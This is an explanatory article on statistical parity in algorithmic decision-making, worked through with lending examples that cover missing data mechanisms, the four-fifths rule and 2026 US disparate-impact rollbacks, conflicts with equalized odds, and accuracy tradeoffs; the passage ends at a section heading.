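# Statistical parity as a fairness criterion: missing data, predictive cost and unfairness to individuals

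## Background: classifiers, protected groups and missing data

Statistical parity is a fairness criterion for decisions about people, such as whom a bank lends to or whom a college admits. A decision rule satisfies it when every protected group, such as men or women, gets the favourable decision at the same rate. Machine learning researchers adopted it because lenders, employers and courts increasingly act on statistical predictions, and unequal rates are one possible sign of unfairness. Most of the difficulty with the criterion comes from the predictions used to make decisions and from gaps in the underlying data.

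### From features to a decision

A classifier is a rule for guessing an unknown fact about a person, usually a yes or a no, from known facts. Lending is a standard example. In the account given in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020), a model uses what the bank knows about an applicant to produce a score, which estimates the probability that the applicant will repay. The bank then picks a threshold and lends to everyone whose score reaches it.

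X stands for an applicant's features, such as income, job and credit history. A stands for the protected group, such as people of one sex or race, whom lawmakers or decision-makers want to shield from discrimination. Y is the true outcome, which is 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 if not. Ŷ (read "Y-hat") is the decision, which is 1 if the bank grants the loan and 0 if it refuses. Some lenders code default as 1 instead, which swaps the false positive and false negative rates. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) calls this a frequent source of confusion.

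Suppose that 200 people apply for the same loan, 100 from group a and 100 from group b. The bank knows one feature, whether an applicant's income is high or low. In both groups 80% of the high earners would repay and 30% of the low earners would, so the scores are 0.8 and 0.3. Group a has 60 high earners and group b has 40. With a threshold of one half, the bank lends to all the high earners and to nobody else. (One half is the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes. A bank that loses more on a default than on a missed good customer would set it higher.)

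| | Would repay (Y = 1) | Would default (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a, loan granted | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Group a, loan refused | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Group b, loan granted | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Group b, loan refused | 18 | 42 | 60 |

Researchers on fairness compute several rates from counts like these, separately for each group.

| Rate | Meaning | Formula | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
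| Selection rate | share of the group that gets a loan | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A) | 60/100 = 60% | 40/100 = 40% |
| Base rate | share of the group that would repay | P(Y = 1 ∣ A) | 60/100 = 60% | 50/100 = 50% |
| True-positive rate | share of would-be repayers who get a loan | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 1, A) | 48/60 = 80% | 32/50 = 64% |
| False-positive rate | share of would-be defaulters who get a loan | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 0, A) | 12/40 = 30% | 8/50 = 16% |

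In group a, 60% of applicants get loans and 60% would repay. The percentages match by coincidence, and the 60 people who get loans are not the same 60 who would repay. In group b, half the applicants would repay but only 40% get a loan. Across both groups, the bank decides correctly in 150 of 200 cases, an accuracy of 75%.

Anyone with columns A and Ŷ can calculate the selection rates. The other rates also require Y, and a real bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

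### Why deleting the group column is not enough

The bank's classifier in the example is group-blind, meaning that it does not use group membership, A, whereas a group-aware classifier may. The selection rates still differ, at 60% and 40%, because income is correlated with group membership. Of the 100 high earners, 60 belong to group a, so someone who knows only that an applicant has a high income can guess "group a" and be right 60% of the time.

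A feature of this kind is called a proxy, and the classic example is neighbourhood. Where people of different races live apart, an address strongly indicates race, so a lender who refuses whole districts can shut out people of colour without asking about race. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork and colleagues list this practice, known as redlining, as a form of discrimination by "redundant encoding", in which other columns repeat what the group column contained. The encoding has its effect even if nobody knows it exists. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) also cites redundant encoding in rejecting "fairness through unawareness", the idea that a classifier is fair if it ignores protected attributes.

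Many weak proxies can also predict group membership when combined. Barocas and colleagues give the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which at the time of writing had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One visit is very weak evidence of a person's sex, but a browsing history holds many signals of the same strength. Suppose that each feature follows a bell curve in each group, that the two group averages are a fifth of a standard deviation apart, and that the features are independent within each group. If the groups are of equal size, the best guess at membership is right 54% of the time from one feature, 84% from 100 features and about 98% from 400. A model trained on that many features without A can therefore learn nearly the same function as a model trained with A.

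This point applies to large sets of features. Barocas and colleagues concede that a short, hand-picked list may contain no good proxy for group membership. They add that leaving out group membership can still do harm in that case, for instance when the right medication depends on causes that correlate with race.

### What can be missing

An applicant may leave the income box blank. The bank then lacks one feature value, and the rest of the row is intact.

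Sometimes the outcome or the whole record is missing, which leaves a larger gap. Refused applicants never receive a loan to repay, so the bank has no Y for them and can train its model only on past borrowers. Mitchell and colleagues discuss this problem as selective labels. People who never applied, perhaps because the bank directed its offers at other people, do not appear in the data at all.

The group label can be missing too. A bank may have full records of income and repayment but no record of anyone's sex or race, so it cannot count selection rates by group directly. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) is about how to estimate these rates in such cases.

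Most causes of missing data are mundane. In *Fairness and Missing Values*, Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues (2019) mention people who tire halfway through a long form, questions that apply only to some respondents, private questions that people skip, and records that clerks or machines lose. They also suggest that gaps may differ between groups, because members of protected groups may withhold information they think others could use against them.

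### Why it is missing

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin classified missing data by what the probability of a value being missing depends on. Statisticians call the process that determines this probability the missingness mechanism. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) illustrates it with a school that surveys its students' age, gender and obesity. M = 1 means that a student's weight is missing.

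- Missing completely at random (MCAR): some students lose their questionnaires by accident. M has nothing to do with age, gender or weight.
- Missing at random (MAR): rebellious teenagers refuse to give their weight, whatever it is. M depends on age, which the school knows from its records, and among students of the same age the gaps fall by chance.
- Missing not at random (MNAR): obese students feel embarrassed and leave the question out. M depends on the very value that is absent.

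"Missing at random" (MAR) is a poor name, since the gaps are random only after accounting for the recorded data. Whether gaps are MAR therefore depends partly on what was recorded. Stef van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale that fails more often on soft surfaces. The gaps are MAR if the surface is recorded and nothing else affects the failures. Suppose, similarly, that members of group b leave the income box on a bank's form blank more often, for reasons unrelated to income. The gaps are MAR as long as the bank keeps the group column. If the bank deletes that column for the sake of fairness, it loses the record of what caused the gaps, and they can become missing not at random (MNAR).

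Data can show that MCAR is false. Suppose 5 applicants in group a and 20 in group b leave the income box blank. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, so M depends on the group, which violates MCAR. Roderick Little's 1988 test makes such comparisons across all the columns at once. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used it to reject MCAR for Adult and COMPAS, two of the datasets that fairness researchers use most.

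Passing such a test proves much less than failing it. Berrett and Samworth (2022), in *Optimal nonparametric testing of Missing Completely At Random*, describe an observer who draws numbers from a bell curve centred on zero and records only those that are not negative. Whether a number is missing depends entirely on its value. Yet the data look exactly like a sample from the non-negative half of the curve in which each number had an even chance of going missing, so no test can tell the two apart. Berrett and Samworth proved that a departure from MCAR is detectable only when the recorded parts of the data could not all come from one population. For example, if each record contains only two of three variables, and the three pairs have correlations of 0.71, 0.71 and −0.71, each correlation is possible by itself, but no single population has all three.

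The literature appears to disagree about whether MAR can be tested. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues write that it cannot, because a test would need the missing values. They are right when only one column has gaps. The bank sees 32 high incomes, 48 low ones and 20 blanks in group b. These counts fit a group with 40 high earners whose blanks are unrelated to income (8 high, 12 low), but they fit equally well a group with only 32 high earners in which every blank hides a low income. Mohan and Pearl showed that MAR can be tested when two or more columns have gaps, provided that one defines it as a relation between variables, as above, and not in Rubin's original, slightly weaker way. If the job column also has blanks, MAR implies that among applicants of the same group who stated their income, income is unrelated to whether the job is blank. If the high earners among them skip the job question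 more often, MAR is false and the data are MNAR. Such a test can only refute MAR. Data that pass may still be MNAR, so the analyst has to argue from knowledge of how the gaps arose.

### Deletion, imputation and the indicator

Complete-case deletion, also called listwise deletion, drops every record with a missing value. It is the default in many statistical packages, and Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2025), in *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques*, cite a review in which 81% of studies across disciplines used it. Under MCAR it gives unbiased averages and regression weights, as van Buuren notes in *Ad-hoc solutions*, but it discards data. When data are not MCAR, it can also distort the sample. In the loan example, the bank would discard 25 forms, 20 of them from group b, and group b's share of the file would fall from 50% to 46%.

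Imputation fills each gap with an estimated value, such as the column's average or most common value, a prediction from the person's other features, or a value taken from the most similar people in the dataset. This keeps every row, but Bhatti and colleagues warn that most methods that fill in a single value bias later estimates and make them look more certain than they are.

Missingness indicators add M to the data as extra yes-or-no features, each recording whether a value is absent. Analysts often combine them with imputation. According to *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025), the indicators can reduce prediction error if the gaps are related to the outcome Y. The experiments in *Imputation for prediction* (2024) found the largest gains where the imputed values were poor. They also tested shuffling the indicators within each row, which preserved the number of gaps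 but not their location. The shuffled indicators made predictions worse, so the benefit comes from knowing which values are absent and not only how many. The exception was XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, where the shuffled indicators made no difference.

The indicator has a drawback for a bank that wants to be group-blind. It is a stronger proxy for group membership than income is, since 20 of the 25 applicants with a blank income box belong to group b.

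### The datasets

Much of the experimental work uses the same few public datasets. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, reviewed more than 500 articles on fairness and found Adult in 118 of them, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35.

The Adult dataset covers 48,842 people from a US survey of March 1994, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. About 7% of the rows have missing values. The $50,000 threshold is awkward because Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Retiring Adult* that only about 11% of women and 12% of Black people earned more than that in 1994.

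COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The COMPAS dataset covers defendants whom the tool scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and records who went back to jail on a new charge within two years. The label therefore measures arrests, which depend on policing as well as crime.

The German Credit dataset describes borrowers at a bank in southern Germany from 1973 to 1975 and whether they paid every instalment on time. It contains only people who got a loan, so the outcomes of refused applicants are missing. The group label for sex is effectively missing too, because one code covers both single men and married, separated or divorced women. Fabris and colleagues point out that many articles have used "sex" from this dataset anyway.

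Ding and colleagues built the American Community Survey tasks to replace Adult, using 2014 to 2018 data from a much larger census survey. The five tasks are to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, has public health insurance, lived at the same address a year earlier, has a job, or commutes for more than 20 minutes. The income task alone includes 1.66 million people for 2018.

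## Statistical parity defined and told apart from other criteria

Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, requires the decision Ŷ to be statistically independent of the protected group A, written Ŷ ⊥ A. With two groups and a yes-or-no decision, independence means equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A = b)

The true outcome Y does not appear in the formula. The bank in the lending example violates parity because it lends to 60% of group a and 40% of group b, and it would still violate it even if everyone it refused would have defaulted.

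One can also check parity by comparing each group's share of the borrowers with its share of the applicants. As long as the bank lends to someone, parity holds exactly when the two shares are equal for every group. In the example, group a makes up half the applicants but 60 of the 100 borrowers, so parity fails. Auditors of a Dutch student-grant programme used this test, and Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) prove in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that it is equivalent to equal selection rates.

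### Measuring the distance from parity

Few classifiers satisfy parity exactly, so researchers measure how far a classifier is from it. According to *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility* (2020), the two most common measures are the difference between the groups' selection rates and the ratio of those rates. The difference, or parity gap, is 60% − 40% = 20 percentage points for the bank. The ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, which is 40/60, or 0.67. Under exact parity, the gap is 0 and the ratio is 1.

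The gap and the ratio can rank classifiers in opposite orders. Selection rates of 98% and 79% have a gap of 19 points and a ratio of 0.81, while rates of 2% and 1% have a gap of only one point but a ratio of 0.5. The ratio, unlike the gap, depends on whether one counts acceptances or refusals. At selection rates of 98% and 79%, the refusal rates are 2% and 21%, so one group is refused more than ten times as often as the other.

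Some decisions have more than two possible outcomes, such as several loan offers on different terms. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork and colleagues cover these cases with the total variation distance, which adds up the differences between two distributions P and Q over all outcomes o and halves the sum:

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(o) − Q(o)|

A classifier satisfies parity "up to bias ε" if the distance between the two groups' outcome distributions is at most ε. For the bank, the distance is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, the same as the parity gap. When ε = 0, the outcome is exactly independent of group membership.

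With more than two outcomes, the total variation distance can exceed the gap for any single outcome. Suppose a bank has four loan offers, ordered from best to worst. Group a receives them in shares of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, and group b in shares of 20%, 20%, 30% and 30%. The gap for each offer is 10 points, but the total variation distance is 0.2, because 60% of group a and 40% of group b get one of the two better offers. In *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective*, Sheng, Zhang and Diao (2025) give a common alternative definition, which uses the largest gap between any two groups for any one outcome. It extends easily to many groups, but here it gives only 0.1.

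### One threshold or every threshold

Parity of decisions depends on the threshold. If the bank in the lending example lowered its threshold to 0.25, it would lend to all 200 applicants and satisfy parity, although the scores would still differ between the groups. Decisions can also satisfy parity while scores differ when the threshold accepts some applicants and rejects others. Suppose another bank scores 100 people from each group as follows.

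| Score | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 50 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the bank lends to 50% of each group. At 0.7, it would lend to 10% of group a and 40% of group b. If the bank also uses the score to set the interest rate, most borrowers in group a would pay more than most borrowers in group b, even at the lower threshold.

A stronger version of parity requires the score R to be independent of the group A (R ⊥ A). Selection rates are then equal across groups at every threshold. Sheng and colleagues describe the usual measure for this version, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest parity gap at any threshold. It is 0.3 in the table above. A bank that makes one yes-or-no decision at a fixed threshold may only need parity of decisions. If it sells the scores to other lenders, who choose their own thresholds, only the stronger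 version guarantees parity in their decisions.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known legal use of parity is a rule of thumb in US employment law. In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the ban on job discrimination, and other agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, a hiring procedure is suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. The rule does not apply to lending, but if it did, the bank's ratio of 0.67 would fail. With 60 loans to group a, the bank would need to make at least 48 to group b to pass.

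Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, describe the rule as statistical parity with some leeway. They add that vendors of hiring software treat it as a hard constraint, and that the demo of AI Fairness 360, a model-auditing toolkit, reports parity as satisfied whenever the ratio is at least four fifths.

In court, a large difference in selection rates has traditionally been only the start of a case. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026), a Courthouse News report, describes the steps under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The plaintiff had to show that a specific policy caused a significant disparity. The employer could answer that the policy served a legitimate business purpose, and the plaintiff then had to show that a less discriminatory alternative existed. This form of liability,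 called disparate impact, does not require proof of intent.

On 9 June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional because they allowed liability for unequal effects alone and pressed employers to make decisions by race. In its view, the law forbids only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and tests and background checks are presumed to be job-related. Former EEOC leaders replied, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell, that the Supreme Court has held for years that courts can enforce Title VII's disparate-impact provisions as written, and that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

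The Transportation Department also announced in June that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations on disparate impact, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department dropped its own rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* describes a similar decision by the Federal Trade Commission in August.

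The EEOC is likely to drop the four-fifths rule itself next. The National Law Review reports that the agency's July agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines, effective January 2027. The White House was reviewing the proposal in October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Other agencies could still apply the guidelines, and workers could still sue under Title VII, which only Congress can amend. But workers might have less data to draw on, because the EEOC (2026) also proposed in July to end the reports in which employers give the demographic make-up of their workforces.

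### Equalized odds and calibration

Two other families of criteria take the true outcome into account. Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, requires equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates across groups. Among people who would repay a loan, every group then has the same chance of getting one, and the same holds among people who would default. Calibration within groups requires scores to match actual repayment rates in each group. For example, 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 should repay, whichever group they belong to.

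| Criterion | Independence condition | Quantity compared | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Ŷ ⊥ A | selection rate | 60% | 40% |
| Equalized odds | Ŷ ⊥ A given Y | true-positive rate | 80% | 64% |
| | | false-positive rate | 30% | 16% |
| Calibration | Y ⊥ A given R | share repaying at score 0.8 | 80% | 80% |
| | | share repaying at score 0.3 | 30% | 30% |

The bank's scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, but its decisions violate both parity and equalized odds because group a has more high earners. The bank rejects everyone with a low income, and applicants who would repay are more likely to have a low income in group b than in group a.

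A perfect classifier would satisfy equalized odds, with a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 0% in each group. But it would violate parity, because it would lend to the 60% of group a and the 50% of group b who would repay. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) cites this as an advantage of equalized odds, unless the purpose is affirmative action. It is an advantage only if Y records what it should.

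Calibration conflicts with the stronger form of parity when groups have different base rates. If a score is calibrated within a group, its average over the group equals the group's base rate. Groups with different base rates therefore have different average scores, so the score cannot be independent of the group. The bank's average scores, for example, are 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60 in group a and 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50 in group b. Decisions at one threshold can still satisfy parity. If the scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in the earlier table are calibrated, the two groups have base rates of 48% and 57%, but the bank lends to half of each.

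### Why parity and equalized odds conflict

Let p be a group's base rate and q its selection rate. The people who get loans consist of would-be repayers and would-be defaulters, so in each group

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR,

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Under equalized odds these two rates are the same in both groups. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

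q_a − q_b = (p_a − p_b)(TPR − FPR).

Parity makes the left side zero. If the base rates differ, TPR must therefore equal FPR, so applicants who would repay and those who would default have the same chance of a loan. The decision then carries no information about Y. A lottery has this property, and so does lending in alphabetical order if surnames are unrelated to repayment.

The equation also gives the size of the conflict. The base rates in the lending example differ by 10 points, so a classifier with equalized odds cannot have a parity gap of more than 10 points. With a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% in both groups, the bank would lend to 56% of group a and 50% of group b. The better the classifier separates repayers from defaulters, the closer the gap comes to 10 points.

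Bargh and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had already established the incompatibility, but they add a way to draw it. Once a common selection rate q is fixed, the equation for each group becomes a straight line on a graph of TPR against FPR. Lines for groups with different base rates cross only where TPR = FPR = q. Away from that point, someone must choose which error rate will differ between the groups. For example, if the bank lent to half of each group and kept the false-positive rate at 20% in both, the true-positive rate would have to be 70% in group a and 80% in group b.

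Their own example is a bank that preselects mortgage applications for closer study. It has 6,000 applicants with long work experience, a third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom would. If the true-positive rate is 70% and the false-positive rate is 30% in both groups, the bank preselects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. If it instead preselects 30% of each group and keeps the true-positive rate at 70%, the false-positive rate is 10% for experienced workers and 26% for young ones. Of the 600 young workers it then preselects, 460 would not repay on time.

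Bargh and colleagues conclude that auditors without outcome data cannot tell from parity, or from a parity gap, whether error rates are equal. They recommend checking whether base rates differ before relying on parity. This advice is sound but hard to follow, because auditors often choose parity when they lack the outcome data needed to calculate base rates. At best, they can estimate base rates from another source or check how the conclusion changes under several plausible values.

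### What a decision reveals about group membership

Under exact parity, learning the decision tells an observer nothing new about a person's group. This follows from Bayes' rule. For any outcome o,

P(A = a ∣ o) = P(o ∣ A = a) × P(A = a) / P(o),

and parity makes P(o ∣ A = a) equal to P(o), so the right side reduces to P(A = a). In the lending example, someone who learns that an applicant got a loan can guess "group a" and be right 60% of the time. If the bank satisfied parity, the guess would be right 50% of the time, no better than a guess made without knowing the decision.

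Dwork and colleagues try to extend this result to approximate parity in their Proposition 3.1. Let S and T be two groups for which parity holds up to bias ε. They first state that the probability of receiving an outcome in any given set differs by at most ε between members of S and members of T. This is correct and follows directly from the definition of total variation distance.

In the second part, the same limit of ε applies to the difference between the probabilities that a person with a given outcome belongs to S and to T. As printed, this is false. Suppose S and T each have 1,000 members, and the bank selects 2% of S and 1% of T. The parity gap is 0.01, but of the 30 people selected, 20 belong to S and 10 to T, so the two probabilities are two thirds and one third, a difference of 0.33.

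For groups of equal size, the difference between the two probabilities is the parity gap divided by the sum of the two selection rates. For a given gap, this difference becomes large when the outcome is rare. The lending example happens to meet the printed limit exactly because its rates of 60% and 40% add up to 1.

The proposition fails for groups of unequal size even when ε = 0. If S makes up 10% of the population and selection rates are equal, a selected person belongs to S with probability 0.1 and to T with probability 0.9. The proposition requires these probabilities to be equal, but they differ by 0.8. Dwork and colleagues also say informally that an outcome provides no information about membership. This remains true under exact parity if "no information" means no change from the group's share of the population.

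Limiting the ratio of the groups' selection rates repairs the approximate version. The odds that a selected person belongs to S rather than T equal the odds in the population multiplied by the ratio of S's selection rate to T's. If two groups of equal size pass the four-fifths rule, at most 5/9 of those selected, about 56%, come from the favoured group, however rare selection is. Elsewhere in the same paper, Dwork and colleagues define a distance based on such ratios to compare how a classifier treats two individuals. Using it here in place of total variation distance would limit how much any outcome reveals about a person's group.

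### The case for parity

Parity has an advantage over deleting the group column because it constrains the decision rather than the features. Redlining, for example, shows up in the selection rates even when the lender does not use race. The auditor does not need to know which feature is the proxy, or how many weak proxies the model has combined. Dwork and colleagues, who reject parity as a general definition of fairness, grant that it "neutralizes redundant encodings".

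Statistical parity can also be checked without knowing the true outcomes. As Bargh and colleagues point out, reliable outcome data are often scarce, which is one reason legal and professional frameworks include parity. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights calls for comparing group shares when organisations use profiling to select people for investigation. An auditor can make that comparison on the day of the decisions, whereas a lender may wait ten years to learn whether a mortgage was a good risk.

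Even where outcomes exist, they may themselves be unfair. Hertweck and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Reuben Binns, in which a bank's records show that women have repaid less often than men. Lenders may have given men more time when they fell behind, in which case the records would misstate how reliable women are. Hertweck and colleagues call this measurement bias. Alternatively, more women than men may be single parents and find repayment harder. The records would then be accurate but would reflect what Hertweck and colleagues call life's bias, the effect of circumstances on what people become able to do.

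The lending example shows how measurement bias affects the choice of criterion. Suppose that 10 of the 50 recorded defaulters in group b would have repaid if the bank had given them the extra month it routinely gave group a. The true base rate is then 60% in both groups. A classifier that predicted the records perfectly would lend to 60 people in group a and 50 in group b, and it would pass a test of equalized odds. The parity gap of 10 points would be the only sign of a problem. Closing the gap would not ensure that those 10 people got loans, and a classifier that satisfies parity can still be unfair to individuals in other ways.

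Hertweck and colleagues use two cases to argue against the view that parity is the right criterion whenever groups start with equal potential and either measurement bias or unjust circumstances have produced the differences between them. They develop this view from earlier work by Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian.

The first case concerns a severe congenital disorder. Everyone has the same natural risk, but discrimination has forced the mothers of one group to live near polluting factories, so more of their children would be born with the disorder without treatment. A treatment during pregnancy cures it but causes monthly migraines, and a perfect test shows who needs the treatment. The test selects more people from the polluted neighbourhoods and so violates parity. Nobody has reason to object, since everyone who needs the treatment gets it and everyone else is better off without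 it. Enforcing parity would require misdiagnosing at least one person. An unjust cause of a difference between groups is therefore not enough to justify demanding parity.

In the second case, drones rescue people from a flood. One group lives mostly in a dense city and the other mostly in the suburbs, and this difference is not the result of injustice. Sending the drones where they save the most lives would give the city group perhaps ten times the chance of rescue. Hertweck and colleagues argue that everyone has an equal claim to be saved, so fairness requires parity, at least as one aim to balance against the number of lives saved. They admit that this case is less robust than the first, and readers who think only the number of lives saved should matter will reject it. If the argument succeeds, parity can be a fair demand even without a past injustice to correct.

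The medical case depends on a perfect test and on a treatment that harms those who do not need it. Lending is partly similar, because a loan can harm a borrower who defaults. But the bank's classifier is far from perfect. It refuses 12 people in group a and 18 in group b who would have repaid, and all of them would have been better off with a loan. They can complain that they were wrongly refused, which nobody in the medical case can, but parity does not necessarily reduce such errors.

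In *Group Fairness*, Räz (2021) defends parity more directly. He re-examines the objections in *Fairness Through Awareness* and *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* and finds the case against parity "rather weak". He also argues that parity has a distinctive role among fairness criteria. In his favour, an example of a classifier that satisfies parity but still treats people unfairly shows only that parity is not sufficient for fairness, and parity could still be necessary. To show that parity is sometimes the wrong requirement, a critic needs a case in which enforcing it does harm, such as the medical one, or evidence of how much it worsens predictions.

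## The cost of parity: using the best predictors less

A bank that wants to predict repayment accurately uses the features that best separate repayers from defaulters. If such a feature is more common in one group than another, using it produces unequal selection rates. Parity therefore limits how much the bank may use it.

### The lending example with a stronger predictor

A starker version of the lending example makes this limit easy to calculate. Each group again has 100 applicants, and the bank knows one yes-or-no feature, F, about each of them. F could be a high income, a long credit history or even a fully completed form. In both groups, 90% of people with F would repay, compared with 20% of people without it. But 60 people in group a have F, and only 20 in group b do.

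| | With F: repay / default | Without F: repay / default | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 54 / 6 | 8 / 32 | 62% |
| Group b | 18 / 2 | 16 / 64 | 34% |

The most accurate rule is to lend to exactly the people with F. The bank then decides correctly in 168 of 200 cases, an accuracy of 84%, but it lends to 60% of one group and 20% of the other. This parity gap of 40 points is wider than the 28-point difference in base rates, because the bank lends to everyone with a 90% chance of repaying and to no one with a 20% chance.

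Suppose that the bank must be group-blind. It can lend to people with F with some probability s and to people without F with some probability t, but both probabilities must be the same in the two groups. The selection rates are 0.6s + 0.4t in group a and 0.2s + 0.8t in group b, so

parity gap = 0.4 × (s − t).

The 0.4 is the difference in how common F is, and s − t measures how much the bank relies on it. If the bank tolerates a gap of 10 points, having F can raise an applicant's chance of a loan by at most 25 points. Exact parity requires s = t, so the bank has to ignore F. Only 96 of the 200 applicants would repay, so its most accurate policy is then to lend to nobody, which is the right decision for 52% of applicants.

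A group-aware bank has better options because it can change its decisions in one group only. Each extra loan to someone in group b without F closes the gap by one point. It also reduces the number of correct decisions by 0.6 on average, since refusing such a person is right 80% of the time and lending only 20%. Refusing someone in group a with F closes the gap by the same amount but reduces the number of correct decisions by 0.8 on average. The bank therefore reaches parity with the fewest wrong decisions by making 40 extra loans in group b, to half of the 80 people there without F. Both selection rates are then 60%, and accuracy is 72%. The bank has no information for choosing among the 80, so it must draw lots.

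### The best accuracy at each parity gap

A bank can also close only part of the gap. In the example, each point closed lowers accuracy by 0.3 percentage points for a group-aware bank and 0.8 for a group-blind one. Halving the gap to 20 points reduces the group-aware bank's accuracy to 78%. The group-blind bank has to refuse half of the people with F to halve the gap, which reduces its accuracy to 68%.

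Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, use a general formula for the best group-aware rule. Under a limit on the parity gap, the bank still uses a threshold in each group, but the two thresholds move away from one half in opposite directions:

favoured group: ½ + λ/(2π_a)  other group: ½ − λ/(2π_b)

Here π is a group's share of the applicants, and λ is the accuracy lost for each further unit of gap closed. In the lending example both shares are one half, so the threshold is ½ + λ in group a and ½ − λ in group b. At λ = 0.3, group a's threshold is 0.8, which everyone with F still passes, and group b's is 0.2, low enough to admit people without F. The formula assumes that few people share exactly the same score, and the lottery is needed only because 80 people in group b are tied at 0.2.

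The smaller group's threshold moves further, since each changed decision has a larger effect on its selection rate. If group b made up 10% of applicants, its threshold would move nine times as far as group a's.

Sharma and colleagues then estimate the curve of best accuracies from two facts, each person's group and probability of a positive outcome. They tested this on the Adult dataset with probabilities from a simple statistical model, and none of the methods they compared had a lower error than the estimated curve at the same level of fairness. If the probabilities are good, a developer can use such a curve to see how much of a classifier's loss of accuracy is unavoidable and how much comes from a poor method.

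### Using the group in training but not in decisions

Separate thresholds require the bank to treat applicants differently by group, which discrimination law often forbids. Some researchers have therefore designed methods that use the group column while training a model but withhold it when the model makes decisions. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call these methods disparate learning processes. The methods penalise the model during training when its decisions correlate with group membership, so it learns to favour people whose other features resemble those of the disadvantaged group.

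Suppose that 60% of group b and 20% of group a live in the north of the town. Within each group, address is unrelated to F and does not affect anyone's chance of repaying. The bank can now lend to everyone who has F or lives in the north. This adds 8 loans in group a and 48 in group b, so both selection rates are 68%. The rule is group-blind, and its accuracy is 67%, well above the 52% possible without the address. Address is useless for predicting repayment, but it is useful here because it is a proxy for the group. Lipton and colleagues warn that these methods give developers a reason to add such features.

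The rule also helps the wrong people in some cases. It gives loans to 8 people in group a because they live in the north, and turns away 32 people in group b who are just as likely to repay but live elsewhere.

Lipton and colleagues showed the same effect with invented hiring data. Employers had hired on work experience alone, men had an average of 11 years of it and women 5, and women had longer hair. A classifier without a fairness constraint was 96% accurate, but it hired women at 26% of the rate for men. When they applied an existing method of this kind, hiring rates became nearly equal and accuracy fell to 74%. The new classifier counted long hair in an applicant's favor. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and hired long-haired men with much less.

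Their second test used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers simulated past discrimination by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. The other columns predicted sex only weakly, but 43 applicants still lost their places when the researchers applied the fairness method. Five of them were women, all with features more typical of male applicants.

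Group-specific thresholds avoid this problem because they keep the order of applicants within each group. Lipton and colleagues prove that they are also at least as accurate as any group-blind rule with the same selection rates. If a bank lends to 60 people in a group, it makes the fewest mistakes by choosing the 60 most likely to repay. A group-blind rule either chooses the same 60 or replaces some of them with people less likely to repay. In the admissions data, thresholds achieved almost exact parity. They were less than one point less accurate than the group-blind method, which never got women's admission rate above 78% of men's.

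The proof assumes that the bank knows each applicant's true probability of repaying. If the bank has few records from a group, its estimates for that group may be poor, and Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that unrepresentative data can make the gains hard to achieve. The two approaches give the same result when the other features fully reveal group membership, because a flexible enough group-blind method can then apply a separate threshold to each group. Such a method would comply with a ban on using the group column but would still treat applicants differently by group, which the ban is meant to prevent.

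### A cost that better predictions cannot remove
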